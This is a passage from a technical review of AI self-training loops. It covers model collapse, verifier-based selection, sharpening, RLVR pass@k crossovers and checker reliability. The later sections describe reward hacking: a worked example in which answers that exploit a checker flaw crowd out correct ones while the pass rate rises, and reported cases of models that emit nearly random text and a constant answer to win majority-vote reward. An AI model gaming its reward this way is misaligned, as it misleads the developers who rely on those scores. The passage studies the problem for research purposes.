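The collapse results assume that each round discards all earlier data. Several replies described by He and colleagues drop this assumption. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) and Kazdan and colleagues (2024) trained each new model on the original real data plus every batch generated since. They proved that the error then stays bounded in linear regression and in fitting bell curves, and found in experiments that accumulating data also prevents collapse in language models and image generators. Dey and Donoho (2024) extended the proof to exponential families, a broad class of standard statistical models.

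Accumulation works in the Gaussian model because each new batch is a smaller share of the pool than the one before, so its noise moves the centre less. Suppose the developer starts with 100 real samples, adds 100 generated ones each round, and always trains on everything. The centre's variance never exceeds 0.0165σ², the same limit as under the 100(t + 1)² schedule, which needs a growing number of generated samples each round. Training on the 100 real samples alone would still be better, with a variance of 0.01σ². Kazdan and colleagues likewise found that accumulation produces a worse final model than real data alone.

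Another remedy is to mix the same real data set into every round. Bertrand and colleagues (2024) showed that this keeps the loop stable if the share of generated data is small enough, and Seddik and colleagues derived a similar limit on that share for their word model. Neither this remedy nor accumulation can produce more information than the original real data held (He and colleagues).

Collecting fresh real data in every round does add information. For this case, He and colleagues calculate how much weight to give the real data relative to the previous model's output. When the two batches are the same size, the best weight on the real data is about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. When estimating the mean of a normal distribution, this weight makes the estimate's variance 38% lower than training on the latest real batch alone.

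The generated data seem to help here, but their value comes from earlier real batches. The developer no longer has those batches, perhaps because privacy rules required deleting them, but the previous model still contains some of their information. A developer who had kept every real batch would do better by using them all.

A learner can still improve even as the share of outside data falls towards zero. In Zenil's version, each model is a mixture of the real distribution, with weight α_t, and the previous model. If α_t is 1/(t + 2), real data make up only 1% of the mixture by the 99th round, but the error has fallen by 99% and keeps shrinking. If α_t is 1/(t + 2)², the error never falls below half its original size. The error shrinks to zero only if the sum of the weights grows without limit. With finite samples, Zenil's sufficient condition also requires the number of real samples per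 round to keep growing.

All these remedies pull the model towards the distribution of the real data. They can prevent collapse and correct errors, but if a loop only imitates a mixture of human text and its own output, nothing in the training moves the model beyond what the human text supports.

### What a checker adds

The main reply to the impossibility argument is that a checker can bring outside information into a self-training loop. The data processing inequality requires Y to depend on D alone, which is no longer true if samples are selected using verdicts that depend on something outside D. In the bridge example, a developer who looks up the opening date and keeps only correct answers gets a model that is always right. Because only two years are possible, one verdict is enough to identify the correct one.

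A checker's yes-or-no verdict carries at most 1 bit of information, and less when one outcome is much more likely. At a pass rate of 30%, 1,000 verdicts carry at most about 880 bits in total. At 1%, they carry at most about 80, so a model that nearly always fails learns much less from the checker per attempt.

Zenil compared closed and open loops using 48 hidden rules, each generating a sequence of zeros and ones. A program received the first eight digits, chose a rule that fitted them, and then received one more digit in each of 14 rounds. In the closed loop, the added digit was the program's own prediction. In the two open loops, it was the true digit, taken from a random position in one and from the position where the program was least certain in the other.

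| Source of each new digit | Accuracy on the next 64 digits | Hidden rules found |
|---|---|---|
| The program's own prediction | 53.8% | 2.1% |
| The true digit at a random position | 99.0% | 87.5% |
| The true digit at the least certain position | 100% | 100% |

In all three loops, the chosen rule fitted the accepted digits perfectly, so the fit did not show whether a loop was improving. The experiment illustrates the argument well but is weak evidence about language models, because its design nearly guarantees the result. The two successful loops also received correct answers, which help more than a checker that only accepts or rejects. In the boosting scheme of Amin and colleagues, an outside labeller likewise supplies correct answers.

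### What computation adds

For mathematics and games, it is less clear what counts as outside information. The rules of arithmetic determine the answer to every sum, and the rules of logic determine a proof checker's verdict. If D already includes those rules, the verdict adds no information in the sense of the inequality, because a program with unlimited computing power could have derived it from D. AlphaZero had the rules of chess from the start, so its progress did not violate the inequality. The inequality limits how much information is available, but it does not determine how much of it a program with limited computing power can use.

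Zenil illustrates this with a list in which exactly one position holds a 1 and the rest hold zeros. If the list has 1,024 positions, the location of the 1 takes 10 bits to specify, and the full list contains all of them. A program that can inspect only half the list learns 5.5 bits on average, while one that can inspect all of the same list learns all 10. Zenil defines accessible information as the most that any procedure within a given computing budget can extract. This amount never falls as the budget grows, and it never exceeds the limit set by the inequality.

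A second experiment by Zenil applied this to hidden rules like those above. The programs were given only 16 digits, while the range of rules they could search grew. At the largest search budget, averaging the predictions of all the rules that fit those digits gave 74.8% accuracy on the next 64, against 54.4% for a small neural network trained on the same 16. Part of that gap reflects extra information, because the search covered a family of rules that included the right one and the network had no equivalent information. But the gains from widening the search on fixed data still support the argument about computation.

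Whether more samples help therefore depends on the target. In mathematics, generating and checking many attempts can turn rules the model already has into answers it can readily give. But no amount of computation will reveal when a particular bridge opened if the training data do not settle it.

### Which loops the argument covers

The impossibility argument applies fully to a loop that trains on all of its own output and nothing else. A model that copies its own output distribution exactly does not change. Copying from a finite number of samples introduces errors that make the model drift, and taking more samples only slows or stops the drift.

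The inequality applies in a weaker form when the model selects its own answers, for example by keeping the most common one or scoring them itself. The model's score can then rise, but on questions of fact it can't rise above what the original training data support. On questions that computation can settle, the information limit may be far above the model's current score, in which case we can infer little from the inequality about how far the loop can go.

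The argument does not cover most of the loops that have produced impressive gains, because those loops used outside information. STaR compared the model's answers with known correct ones, Ferbach and colleagues used people's choices, and AlphaZero used the rules of chess. The theorems of Yang and colleagues also assume a checker whose scores define the target, so they do not conflict with the data processing inequality or the results on collapse.

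Zenil accepts these exceptions but sees the main difficulty in improving across many fields, which would require new tests as well as fixed ones like the rules of chess. A system that writes its own tests may make them easier to pass without becoming more capable. Zenil says it would count against this view if a system that only imitated its own output, with no independent evaluation, kept making discoveries in changing fields that outsiders could verify.

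## The case that the starting model limits the gains

A checker can identify good answers in a self-training loop, but the loop can only keep answers that the current model produces. According to the third position, this keeps the model close to where it started, because the starting model determines which good answers appear often enough to learn from.

### Sharpening

Some models improve without any outside checker. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain these gains as sharpening, in which the model scores its own answers and training moves probability onto the highest-scoring ones. In the version they analyse, an answer's score is the logarithm of the probability that the starting model gives it. The target of this training is therefore a model that always gives the starting model's most likely answer.

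Once the bridge model always gave the newspaper's year, its accuracy could go no higher than 80%. Every sharpened model has a similar limit, set by how often the starting model's most likely answers are right.

A model's most likely answer can be hard to find when answers are long. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and choosing the most likely token at every step can miss the most likely complete answer. Suppose 60% of answers start with A and have one of ten equally likely endings, while the other 40% start with B and all end the same way. Choosing the most likely token at each step always starts with A and leads to an answer with a probability of 6%, even though the answer starting with B has a probability of 40%. Calculating the probability of a given answer is easy, but in the worst case no known algorithm can find the most likely one in a reasonable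 time. Sharpening does this search during training, so that the finished model can give the answer directly. It adds no information to the model, so it doesn't conflict with the data processing inequality.

Huang and colleagues call a model (ε, δ)-sharpened if it gives the starting model's most likely answer with probability at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of prompts. A δ below 1/2 is good enough for most purposes, because the step-by-step choice then finds the answer. The cost of getting there depends on coverage, which they measure with this coefficient:

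C_cov = average over prompts x of 1 / π(y*(x) | x)

Here π(y*(x) | x) is the probability that the starting model gives its most likely answer, y*(x), to prompt x. An answer with probability p takes 1/p attempts on average to appear, so C_cov is the average number of attempts needed to draw the most likely answer. For the original bridge model, which has an 80/20 split, C_cov is 1/0.8 = 1.25.

Their simplest method draws the same number of answers to every prompt, keeps the likeliest and trains on it. The number of generated samples it needs is at most proportional to

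C_cov × log|Π| × log(1/δ) / (δε²)

where |Π| is the number of different models that training could produce. Doubling the coverage coefficient doubles this cost, and halving ε quadruples it. Huang and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can do much better in the worst case, although drawing more answers for harder prompts reduces the factor 1/ε² to 1/ε.

The number of samples needed is polynomial in C_cov, but C_cov can be enormous. If each token of the most likely answer has a probability of 90%, C_cov is about 3 for a ten-token answer, 38,000 for 100 tokens and 1.4 billion for 200. C_cov is also an average over prompts, so a few bad prompts can dominate it. If one prompt in a thousand has a most likely answer with a probability of one in a billion, C_cov is at least a million, even though a developer who tolerates failure on 1% of prompts could ignore that prompt. Huang and colleagues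 also analyse a looser target, which accepts any answer nearly as likely as the best and needs much less coverage.

Reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration, which searches among answers that the model rarely gives, can sometimes avoid the dependence on C_cov. For a simple class of models described by d numbers, Huang and colleagues prove that the number of samples it needs is polynomial in d, while the simple method can need a number exponential in d. The proof assumes that the most likely answer is more probable than every other answer by a fixed margin. Exploration reduces the number of samples needed, but it doesn't raise the level the learner can reach, because the target is still the starting model's most likely answer.

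Huang and colleagues drew 50 answers per question and returned the one with the highest probability. This beat a single random answer for every combination of model and task they tested. Training Phi-3.5-Mini, a small language model, on answers chosen this way raised its accuracy by a relative 19% over the step-by-step choice on the MATH problem set, but by only 2% on the easier GSM8K set. These figures are slightly high because they come from the best point in each training run. For most questions, at least one of the 50 answers was correct, so choosing by the model's own probabilities missed many correct answers that sampling had found.

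*Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (Mohri, Schneider and Wu, 2025) proves another guarantee, for a method that changes a model as little as possible while making it answer differently worded versions of a question in the same way. If a model answers "1931" 80% of the time to one wording and 60% of the time to another, equally common one, the version of the method based on squared distance sets both to 70%. This brings the model closer to any ideal model that is itself consistent, but errors common to both wordings remain.

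### A guarantee for repeated rounds

An outside checker lets the loop train toward correct answers instead of likely ones. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026, accepted at ICML) examines when such a loop is certain to keep improving. In each round, the model generates one answer to each of n questions, the checker accepts n_t of these answers, and training fits a new model to the accepted ones.

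With unlimited samples, a single round of training would reduce the probability of wrong answers to zero and preserve the relative frequencies of correct ones. A model that gives one correct solution 2% of the time and another 1% would then give them two-thirds and one-third of the time. The model would therefore be right on every question it had any chance of answering correctly. Real loops don't achieve this, which is why Liu and colleagues analyse finite samples.

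Under their Theorem 4.1, the new model's expected score is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no lower than

1 − (Z/α_min) × √(2 log(|Π|/δ) / n_t)

Z is the average chance that a question yields an accepted answer, and α_min is that chance for the hardest question. The ratio Z/α_min measures how scarce the hardest question is in the retained data. (The theorem also requires the model class to contain the exact result of the unlimited-sample round.)

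More attempts per question make correct answers to hard questions less scarce in the training data. Suppose half the questions have a success rate of 59% and half have 1%. With one attempt each, the average success rate is 30%, which is 30 times the rate on the hard questions. If the model makes up to 16 attempts per question and the developer keeps the first correct answer, the average chance of getting a correct answer is 3.9 times the chance on a hard question. With up to 100 attempts, it is 1.3 times.

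To link one round to the next, Liu and colleagues assume that at most a fraction γ of questions have a success probability below c times the average, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. Apart from that fraction, the ratio is then at most 1/c. A model with score x retains about nx answers, so its next score is at least

F(x) = 1 − γ − c_δν / (c√(x − c_δ'ν)), where ν = 1/√n

The constant c_δ = √(2 log(|Π|/δ)) grows slowly with the number of possible models. The small correction c_δ'ν allows for a round that happens to keep fewer answers than expected. F describes a feedback loop in which a better model keeps more answers, which raises the guarantee for the next round.

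Suppose γ = 0.05, the small correction is zero and c_δν/c is 0.2. Then F(x) = 0.95 − 0.2/√x. A model that starts at 0.30 has a guaranteed score of 0.58 after one round, 0.69 after two and 0.71 after three. F(x) equals x at two fixed points, about 0.05 and 0.71. Each round raises the guarantee if the model starts between these points and lowers it if the model starts below 0.05.

| Questions per round | Guaranteed improvement starts above | Guarantee stops near |
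|---|---|---|
| Original number | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| Four times as many | 0.011 | 0.84 |
| Sixteen times as many | 0.003 | 0.90 |

The starting threshold is roughly proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of questions, because the first round needs a certain number of correct answers to learn from. A model with a quarter of the accuracy therefore needs about four times as many questions. The distance between the upper fixed point and 0.95 shrinks more slowly, roughly halving each time n quadruples. No number of questions guarantees a score above 0.95. With less than about a third of the original number of questions, F has no fixed points and improvement isn't guaranteed from any starting score.

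These numbers limit only the guaranteed score. With the original budget, a model that starts at 0.90 is guaranteed a score of only 0.74 after one round, but it may well score higher than 0.90. The upper fixed point is only the highest value that Liu and colleagues' lower bound can reach, although they describe it as an inherent bound on iterative self-improvement. Even the limit of 0.95 comes from the method of proof, which leaves out the hardest 5% of questions. Theorem 4.1 includes them, and its guarantee approaches 1 as the number of retained samples grows.

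Theorem 4.1 requires the starting model to have a success probability above some positive minimum on every question. Liu and colleagues justify this by noting that a language model can in principle give any reasonable text a nonzero probability, including a correct solution. Because of this assumption, the theory can't show that a model lacks an ability altogether. A tiny chance of success satisfies the assumption, but the bound is then useless at any feasible number of samples.

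The assumption about c and γ is harder to satisfy. With c = 0.5, γ = 0.05 and an average score of 0.30 on 1,000 questions, the model must have at least a 15% chance of success on at least 950 of them. A model with a 30% chance on every question easily meets this condition, but one that always solves the same 300 and never the other 700 does not. Liu and colleagues assume that the condition holds for every model in a small neighbourhood of the starting one, so it must also continue to hold during training.

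The required sample size depends heavily on how you count possible models. With c = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the worked case needs about 3,400 questions per round if training could produce a million different models. It needs about 18 trillion questions per round if every setting of eight billion 16-bit parameters counts as a different model. Liu and colleagues argue that the effective number of models is much smaller, because fine-tuning a strong model changes it in relatively few independent ways. That is plausible, but it makes F more useful for predicting trends than for choosing how many questions to use.

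### What happened when the budgets changed

Liu and colleagues tested those trends on GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and on the easy part of DeepMind Mathematics, which covers algebra, arithmetic and similar topics. Each model went through three rounds. The table gives starting accuracy in percent and the change in percentage points.

| Model | GSM8K start | Change | DeepMind start | Change |
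|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.0 | −0.3 | 18.9 | +17.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.1 | −0.5 | 37.0 | +17.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.4 | +3.2 | 55.9 | +14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.1 | +2.1 | 74.0 | +9.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.5 | +3.2 | 85.1 | +7.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.6 | +5.2 | 97.9 | −1.2 |

The two weakest models scored lower on GSM8K after training, as expected from the theory if they started below the lower fixed point. But on the standard test set of 1,319 questions, their losses come to about four and six questions, which could easily be chance. The same two models gained the most on the easier exercises, where the strongest model's score fell slightly. Whether a model improved therefore depended on how hard the task was for it, and no model in the table was too weak to improve at all.

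The budget had a clearer effect. With 600 questions per round, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 4.1 points. It dropped from 27.5% to 21.6% in the first round, then recovered about two points over the next two. Accuracy rose by 0.6 points with 1,200 questions per round, 2.7 with 1,800 and 3.2 with 2,400. With 2,400 questions, the gain was 4.0 points with up to four answers per question and 5.3 with up to 16.

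These results support the claim that small batches can do harm and larger ones help. They are weaker evidence about the level that repeated training eventually reaches, because they cover only three rounds and sample budgets that differ by a factor of four. Qwen3-8B normally scores far above 27.5% on GSM8K, so some of the gain may have come from adapting to unusually restrictive test conditions.

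For more control, Liu and colleagues used an artificial task in which Llama-3.2-1B had to find the length of the shortest path between two points in a network. They varied the networks so that the model's starting accuracy ranged from 6% to 78%. Its accuracy tended to fall from round to round on the easiest versions and became unstable on the hardest, where the model sometimes stopped solving paths of a certain length. Progress often slowed after two rounds, while accuracy was still well below 100%. The theory is consistent with these results but doesn't predict the declines, because a weak guarantee doesn't rule out improvement.

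### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

In the exact calculation with unlimited samples, training on one question doesn't affect the others. In a real model, all questions share the same parameters, so practice on one can help or harm another. Researchers studying reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) have long disagreed about whether these effects can take a model beyond its starting abilities. In RLVR, the model answers each problem several times, a checker marks the answers, and training makes correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. RLVR usually raises pass@1, so the disagreement is about whether the trained model can solve problems that the starting model could not.

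*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter starting model was about nine percentage points ahead with 128 attempts. In another run, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt but fell with 256. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it already had, but also makes it lose some of them.

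Lucky guesses could have produced the same pattern, since a model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right number by bad reasoning. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The same crossover appeared on programming problems, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests.

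A crossover shows that training made some problems harder to solve. But pass@k is an average over problems, so the model may also have learned to solve a few new ones, with a larger number of losses outweighing them. Comparing the lists of solved problems is a more direct way to check. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the starting model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. But that competition has only 30 problems, and the lists depend on how many attempts each model gets.

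Yue and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives each successive token of a text a high probability. The starting model had low perplexity on the trained model's solutions, so they looked like its own typical work. This test covered two problems with 16 solutions each, and it is weak evidence of how often the starting model would succeed. At a perplexity of 1.2, a given 1,000-token solution has a probability of about one in 10^79. The success rate depends on the combined probability of all correct solutions, which perplexity doesn't measure. Still, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) gives further evidence that the starting model matters, citing studies that found habits such as backtracking and checking one's work in models before any reinforcement learning.

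A model trained on solutions from a stronger teacher did better than its starting model at every k that Yue and colleagues tested. The same kind of network can therefore learn to solve more problems when a teacher's solutions bring in outside information, so the crossovers they found under RLVR don't come from a limit of the model class.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a reply to Yue and colleagues, counts an ability as new if training lets the model solve problems that it could not solve before in the same large number of attempts. It also explains that ordinary RLVR struggles to produce such abilities because the model most needs new reasoning on the problems it never solves, and these give it nothing to learn from, as in STaR.

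By this test, making a model more reliable at individual steps can give it new abilities. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the starting model gets each step right half the time. It succeeds about once in a million attempts, so 10,000 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If practice on other problems raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it succeeds 36% of the time. The starting model could already do every step, but for practical purposes only the trained model can solve the problem. So the two sides can agree on how the probabilities changed and still disagree about whether to call the result a new ability.

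### Retesting the crossovers

Some replies to Yue and colleagues blamed the choice of metric. Others, including the 2025 paper on a model called ProRL, argued that earlier runs had stopped too soon and that prolonged training would give a different result. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, retested ProRL and eight other public models. (This is not the Yang of *Spend Wisely*.)

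The usual plots can mislead because the values at different k come from the same set of answers. If the trained model scores low by chance at k = 100, it will score low at k = 101 too, so separate error bars for each k can't establish that two curves really cross. Yang calculated a confidence band for the difference between the curves across the whole range of k, and counted a crossover only if the band lay above zero at some small k and below zero at a larger one.

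At token limits between 3,000 and 16,000, only one of the nine models passed this test, and it no longer passed after Yang corrected for testing several models. The curves crossed visibly for all four of the models that Yue and colleagues had also used, but only one of the four passed, and its band dipped below zero by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

This doesn't refute Yue and colleagues, because the tests often had little chance of detecting a small loss. In Yang's simulations of ProRL at the 16,000-token limit, a test of 1,000 problems with 256 answers each detected the loss only 21% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take 8,000 problems. Adding problems helps far more than adding answers per problem, because most of the uncertainty comes from which problems are in the test.

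The token limit can change the outcome. An answer cut off by the limit counts as wrong, and the starting models tend to write longer answers. For the model DeepScaleR, Yang found no crossover at 8,000 tokens, an unsupported one at 16,000 and a supported one at 32,000. At the lowest limit, 31% of the starting model's answers were cut off, compared with 12% of the trained model's. On programming problems with a limit of 2,000 tokens, the trained models were cut off more often and did worse than the starting model at every k up to 64.

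Yang's cleanest comparison used 1,060 competition problems, none of them in DeepScaleR's training set, with 128 answers per problem and a limit of about 32,000 tokens. The table gives the trained model's lead over its starting model in percentage points.

| Trained model | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 | Supported crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
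| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

ProRL's crossover is evidence that prolonged training isn't enough to prevent one. But the data don't support a loss for either of the two larger models, so reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably produce a crossover. The comparison can't show whether size made the difference, because there are only two models of each size and the training methods differ. A lead at k = 128 also doesn't rule out a crossover at larger k.

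### Why the curves cross

Yang found that RLVR can help one problem and hurt another of equal difficulty, whereas one might expect pure sharpening to help the easier problems and hurt the hardest. The starting model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. When Yang split the 128 answers into two halves, both showed the same pattern, so chance in the sampling doesn't explain it.

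RLVR improved average performance on the hard problems. The loss at large k came from the 2% to 3% of problems that the starting model had solved at least once and the trained model never did. The trained model finished its answer normally in over 99% of attempts at these problems, but it kept reaching the same wrong result, often the starting model's most common mistake. When Yang gave it up to the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution, it still failed on most of these problems.

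Such losses hardly affect pass@1 but clearly lower pass@k at large k. A problem with a 1% success rate has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. If training lowers the rate to 0.01%, that chance falls to 2.5%, although pass@1 on the problem drops by less than one percentage point. If a model fails all of 128 attempts, its success rate is unlikely to be above about 2%, but it may not be zero.

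To measure pass@k at much larger k, Yang trained several models from the same starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and tested them on 3,000 new problems. The four trained with GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, all fell behind the starting model at around k = 200 and were still behind at k = 4,096. A model trained by supervised fine-tuning, which imitates written solutions, stayed ahead throughout. Training can therefore improve pass@1 without lowering pass@k, although written solutions can contain reasoning that a self-training loop would have to generate.

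These lost problems are a difficulty even for a loop with a growing budget, and the convergence theorems assume they don't occur. If one round cuts the learner's success rate on a problem by a factor of a hundred, the next round needs about a hundred times as many attempts to produce the same number of correct answers.

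## How good must the checker be?

The convergence theorems guarantee the highest attainable score, but only as measured by the checker. If the checker makes mistakes, they may average out over extra samples, or the model may learn them.

### Errors that average out

The theorems still hold if the checker's scores contain random errors that average to zero. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues add that the errors must be independent of the true score. They give a one-paragraph argument instead of a separate proof. The loop keeps each output with a probability equal to its score, so these errors don't change how often an output is kept for training. For example, if an output's true score is 0.6 and the checker gives it 0.5 half the time and 0.7 the other half, the loop still keeps it 60% of the time.

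Training with a noisy checker works only if the noise averages to zero for each output separately. A reward model normally gives the same output the same score every time. Its errors may look random and cancel across many outputs, but the same errors recur in every round of training and push the learner towards outputs that the reward model overrates.

A right-or-wrong checker can't satisfy the condition, because it can only underrate correct answers and overrate wrong ones. Even so, random mistakes only slow the loop down. Suppose the checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, regardless of their content. Its average score is then 0.3 + 0.6r, where r is the share of correct answers, so the model with the highest checker score also has the highest true score. With unlimited samples, each round triples the odds of a correct answer. A model that starts at 30% reaches 56%,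 79% and 92% in three rounds, while a perfect checker would take it to 100% in one.

### Errors that more samples reinforce

Suppose instead that a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, gives ordinary wrong answers 69% of the time, and gives wrong answers that exploit a flaw in the checker 1% of the time. The checker accepts 90% of the correct answers, 10% of the ordinary wrong ones and 95% of the exploits. With unlimited samples, each round multiplies the share of each kind of answer by its acceptance rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%.

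| Rounds | Correct answers | Answers that exploit the flaw | Checker's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1% | 35% |
| 4 | 96% | 4% | 90% |
| 63 | 50% | 50% | 93% |
| 100 | 12% | 88% | 94% |

For four rounds, the loop works almost as well as it does with a reliable checker. After that, the true accuracy falls while the pass rate keeps rising, so a developer who watches only the pass rate would think the learner is still improving.

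Larger batches make this outcome more certain. If the developer keeps only ten samples in the first round, there is a 76% chance that none of them exploits the flaw. In that case, a model that reproduced its training data exactly would never exploit it again. With 1,000 samples, the chance that none exploits the flaw is practically zero.

By the same calculation, if the model can learn any mixture of answers, repeated selection ends with the answers the checker accepts most often. The checker is therefore good enough if it accepts some correct answer more often than any wrong one. False rejections matter much less than false acceptances. If a checker rejects 99% of correct answers and all wrong ones, the loop has to draw a hundred times as many samples, but the model still trains only on correct answers.

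A less flexible model needs a more exact checker. Suppose the Gaussian model has σ = κ = 1 and the checker prefers outputs near 1, while the true score still peaks at 0. Each round of selection then halves the distance between the model's centre and 1. The centre settles around 1 whatever the budget, and with a growing budget it only stays closer to 1. The checker's average score reaches its maximum of 0.71, but the true expected score ends at 0.55 instead of 0.71.

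If the checker's peak is off by b, the true score ends at 0.707 × exp(−b²/4). The peak must be within about 0.2 of the right place to reach 0.70, and within about 0.025 to reach 0.707. A developer who aims closer to the optimum therefore needs a better checker as well as more samples.

### The generation-verification gap

Often the only checker available is the model itself. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model gains by judging its own answers. Their central quantity is the generation-verification gap:

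gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f)

Suppose a model checks its own answers. If 30% of all its answers are correct, and 40% of those it accepts are, the gap is ten percentage points. Training on the accepted answers should raise the average score by at least the gap minus any error in training. Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room for improvement. Here that would be 10/70, or about 14%.

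The study tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, before any fine-tuning for chat. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and then judged its own answers. In one method, the score was the probability the model assigned to the word "Correct". In another, the model wrote out an assessment before giving a score or a verdict. A third method paired the answers in a knockout tournament.

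The smallest models solved some of the mathematics problems but gained nothing from nearly all of these methods. Larger models gained from written assessments, and with some methods the relative gap grew steadily with the compute used to train the original model.

On trivia questions, there was almost no gap at any model size. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% of them correctly, and filtering its answers changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. A model that doesn't know a date, such as the year the bridge opened, is no better at checking it.

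An easy check helps only if the model can carry it out. Checking a completed four-by-four sudoku grid is far easier than filling one in, yet Qwen-2 models with up to seven billion parameters gained essentially nothing from filtering their answers. For the 72-billion-parameter model, 8.8% of answers were correct before filtering and 25.8% after.

Song and colleagues then ran the full loop with four Qwen-1.5 models on the GSM8K word problems. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed for models of 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. It disappeared after one round with the method based on the word "Correct". Some of the first round's improvement came from models learning to put their answers in the required format, which the gap doesn't measure.

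The loop also reduced variety. Pass@k rose with each round at small k but fell at large k. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers, so training removed those answers and the models settled on wrong ones.

A gap of zero means the answers a model accepts are no better on average than all its answers. The gap can reach zero when accuracy is still far below 100%, and drawing more samples won't change that. A stronger outside checker could make the gap positive again, but it too becomes less useful as the learner improves. When Song and colleagues kept the checker fixed and switched to stronger generators, the gap shrank, because the remaining errors were harder to spot.

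Combining the three methods helped a little. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model, the best single method gave a gap of 2.5 points on GSM8K, and accepting only answers that passed all three raised it to 3.7. The methods made partly different mistakes, so each filtered out some errors the others missed, but errors common to all three still got through.

*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) describes a related gap between solver uncertainty and verifier uncertainty. Solver uncertainty is the average of −log p over the model's responses, where p is the probability the model gives each one. Verifier uncertainty is the same average over the responses the model picks as the best of N, and training minimises it. For the original bridge model, solver uncertainty is 0.72 bits. If the model picks the more common year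 each time, verifier uncertainty is 0.32 bits. Once the model always gives that year, both are zero and the gap has closed, with 80% of its answers correct. Both quantities measure confidence, so they would also be zero for a model that was fully confident and always wrong.

### Majority votes and reward hacking

A model can also check itself without writing any assessments, by treating its most common answer as the correct one. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used this as the reward in reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 answers to each problem, and each answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the most common one and 0 otherwise. The vote came from the current model, so the checker changed along with the learner.

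At first this worked well. With each of three training collections, the model's average accuracy on three sets of competition problems roughly doubled at its peak. With two of the collections, the peak matched that of ordinary training on the known correct answers. With the third, a difficult collection of 17,398 problems called DAPO, the model peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three-quarters of the final performance of ordinary training.

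The model's accuracy then collapsed, while training on correct answers kept producing slow gains. At the same moment, the model's reward for agreeing with itself jumped. It had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This is reward hacking, in which a learner raises its reward without doing the intended task.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, trained on science questions with the same kind of reward. Asked how much sugar a solution needed, the model correctly worked out 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same on a question about a rotating wheel. All its attempts gave the same answer, 0, so each earned full reward.

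The collapse goes beyond the sharpening described earlier. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to each question towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. Sharpening alone would leave the model correct on every question where its most likely answer was already correct. But the model uses the same parameters for every question, and giving one answer to everything may be easier to learn than solving each problem.

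Shafayat and colleagues found support for this explanation when they trained the model on just 30 competition problems. The model came to give the same answer each time it tried nearly any given problem, but the answers differed between problems and accuracy stayed high. They suggest that with so few problems, the model's answers to each one soon become consistent, after which the reward no longer pushes the model to change.

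Three remedies reduced the damage:

- The developer can stop at the peak. Correct answers to 1% of the DAPO problems, or about 174 of them, were enough to find it.
- The starting model can supply the votes once and for all. A model that answers 0 to everything then earns little reward, because the labels no longer change with it. Training became much more stable and performed about as well as with changing votes.
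- Training on only the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse, even when the model's own level of agreement decided which problems were easy.

The first remedy adds a little outside information. The second keeps the starting model's errors unchanged, so the checker can get neither worse nor better.

The problem affects several models. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines under majority voting for Qwen2.5-3B and two Qwen3 models. Its own method, which also uses reworded versions of the questions, kept the accuracy of the votes stable. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), it is still unclear when training without correct answers works.

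### A collapse that the checker does not explain

Training can be unstable even with a sound checker. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) used REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, to train Qwen-2.5 models on competitive programming problems. The reward depended on whether each program passed when run. In one long run, the 7-billion-parameter model's pass rate rose from 25% to 81% within about 50 steps, then fell nearly to zero by step 200.

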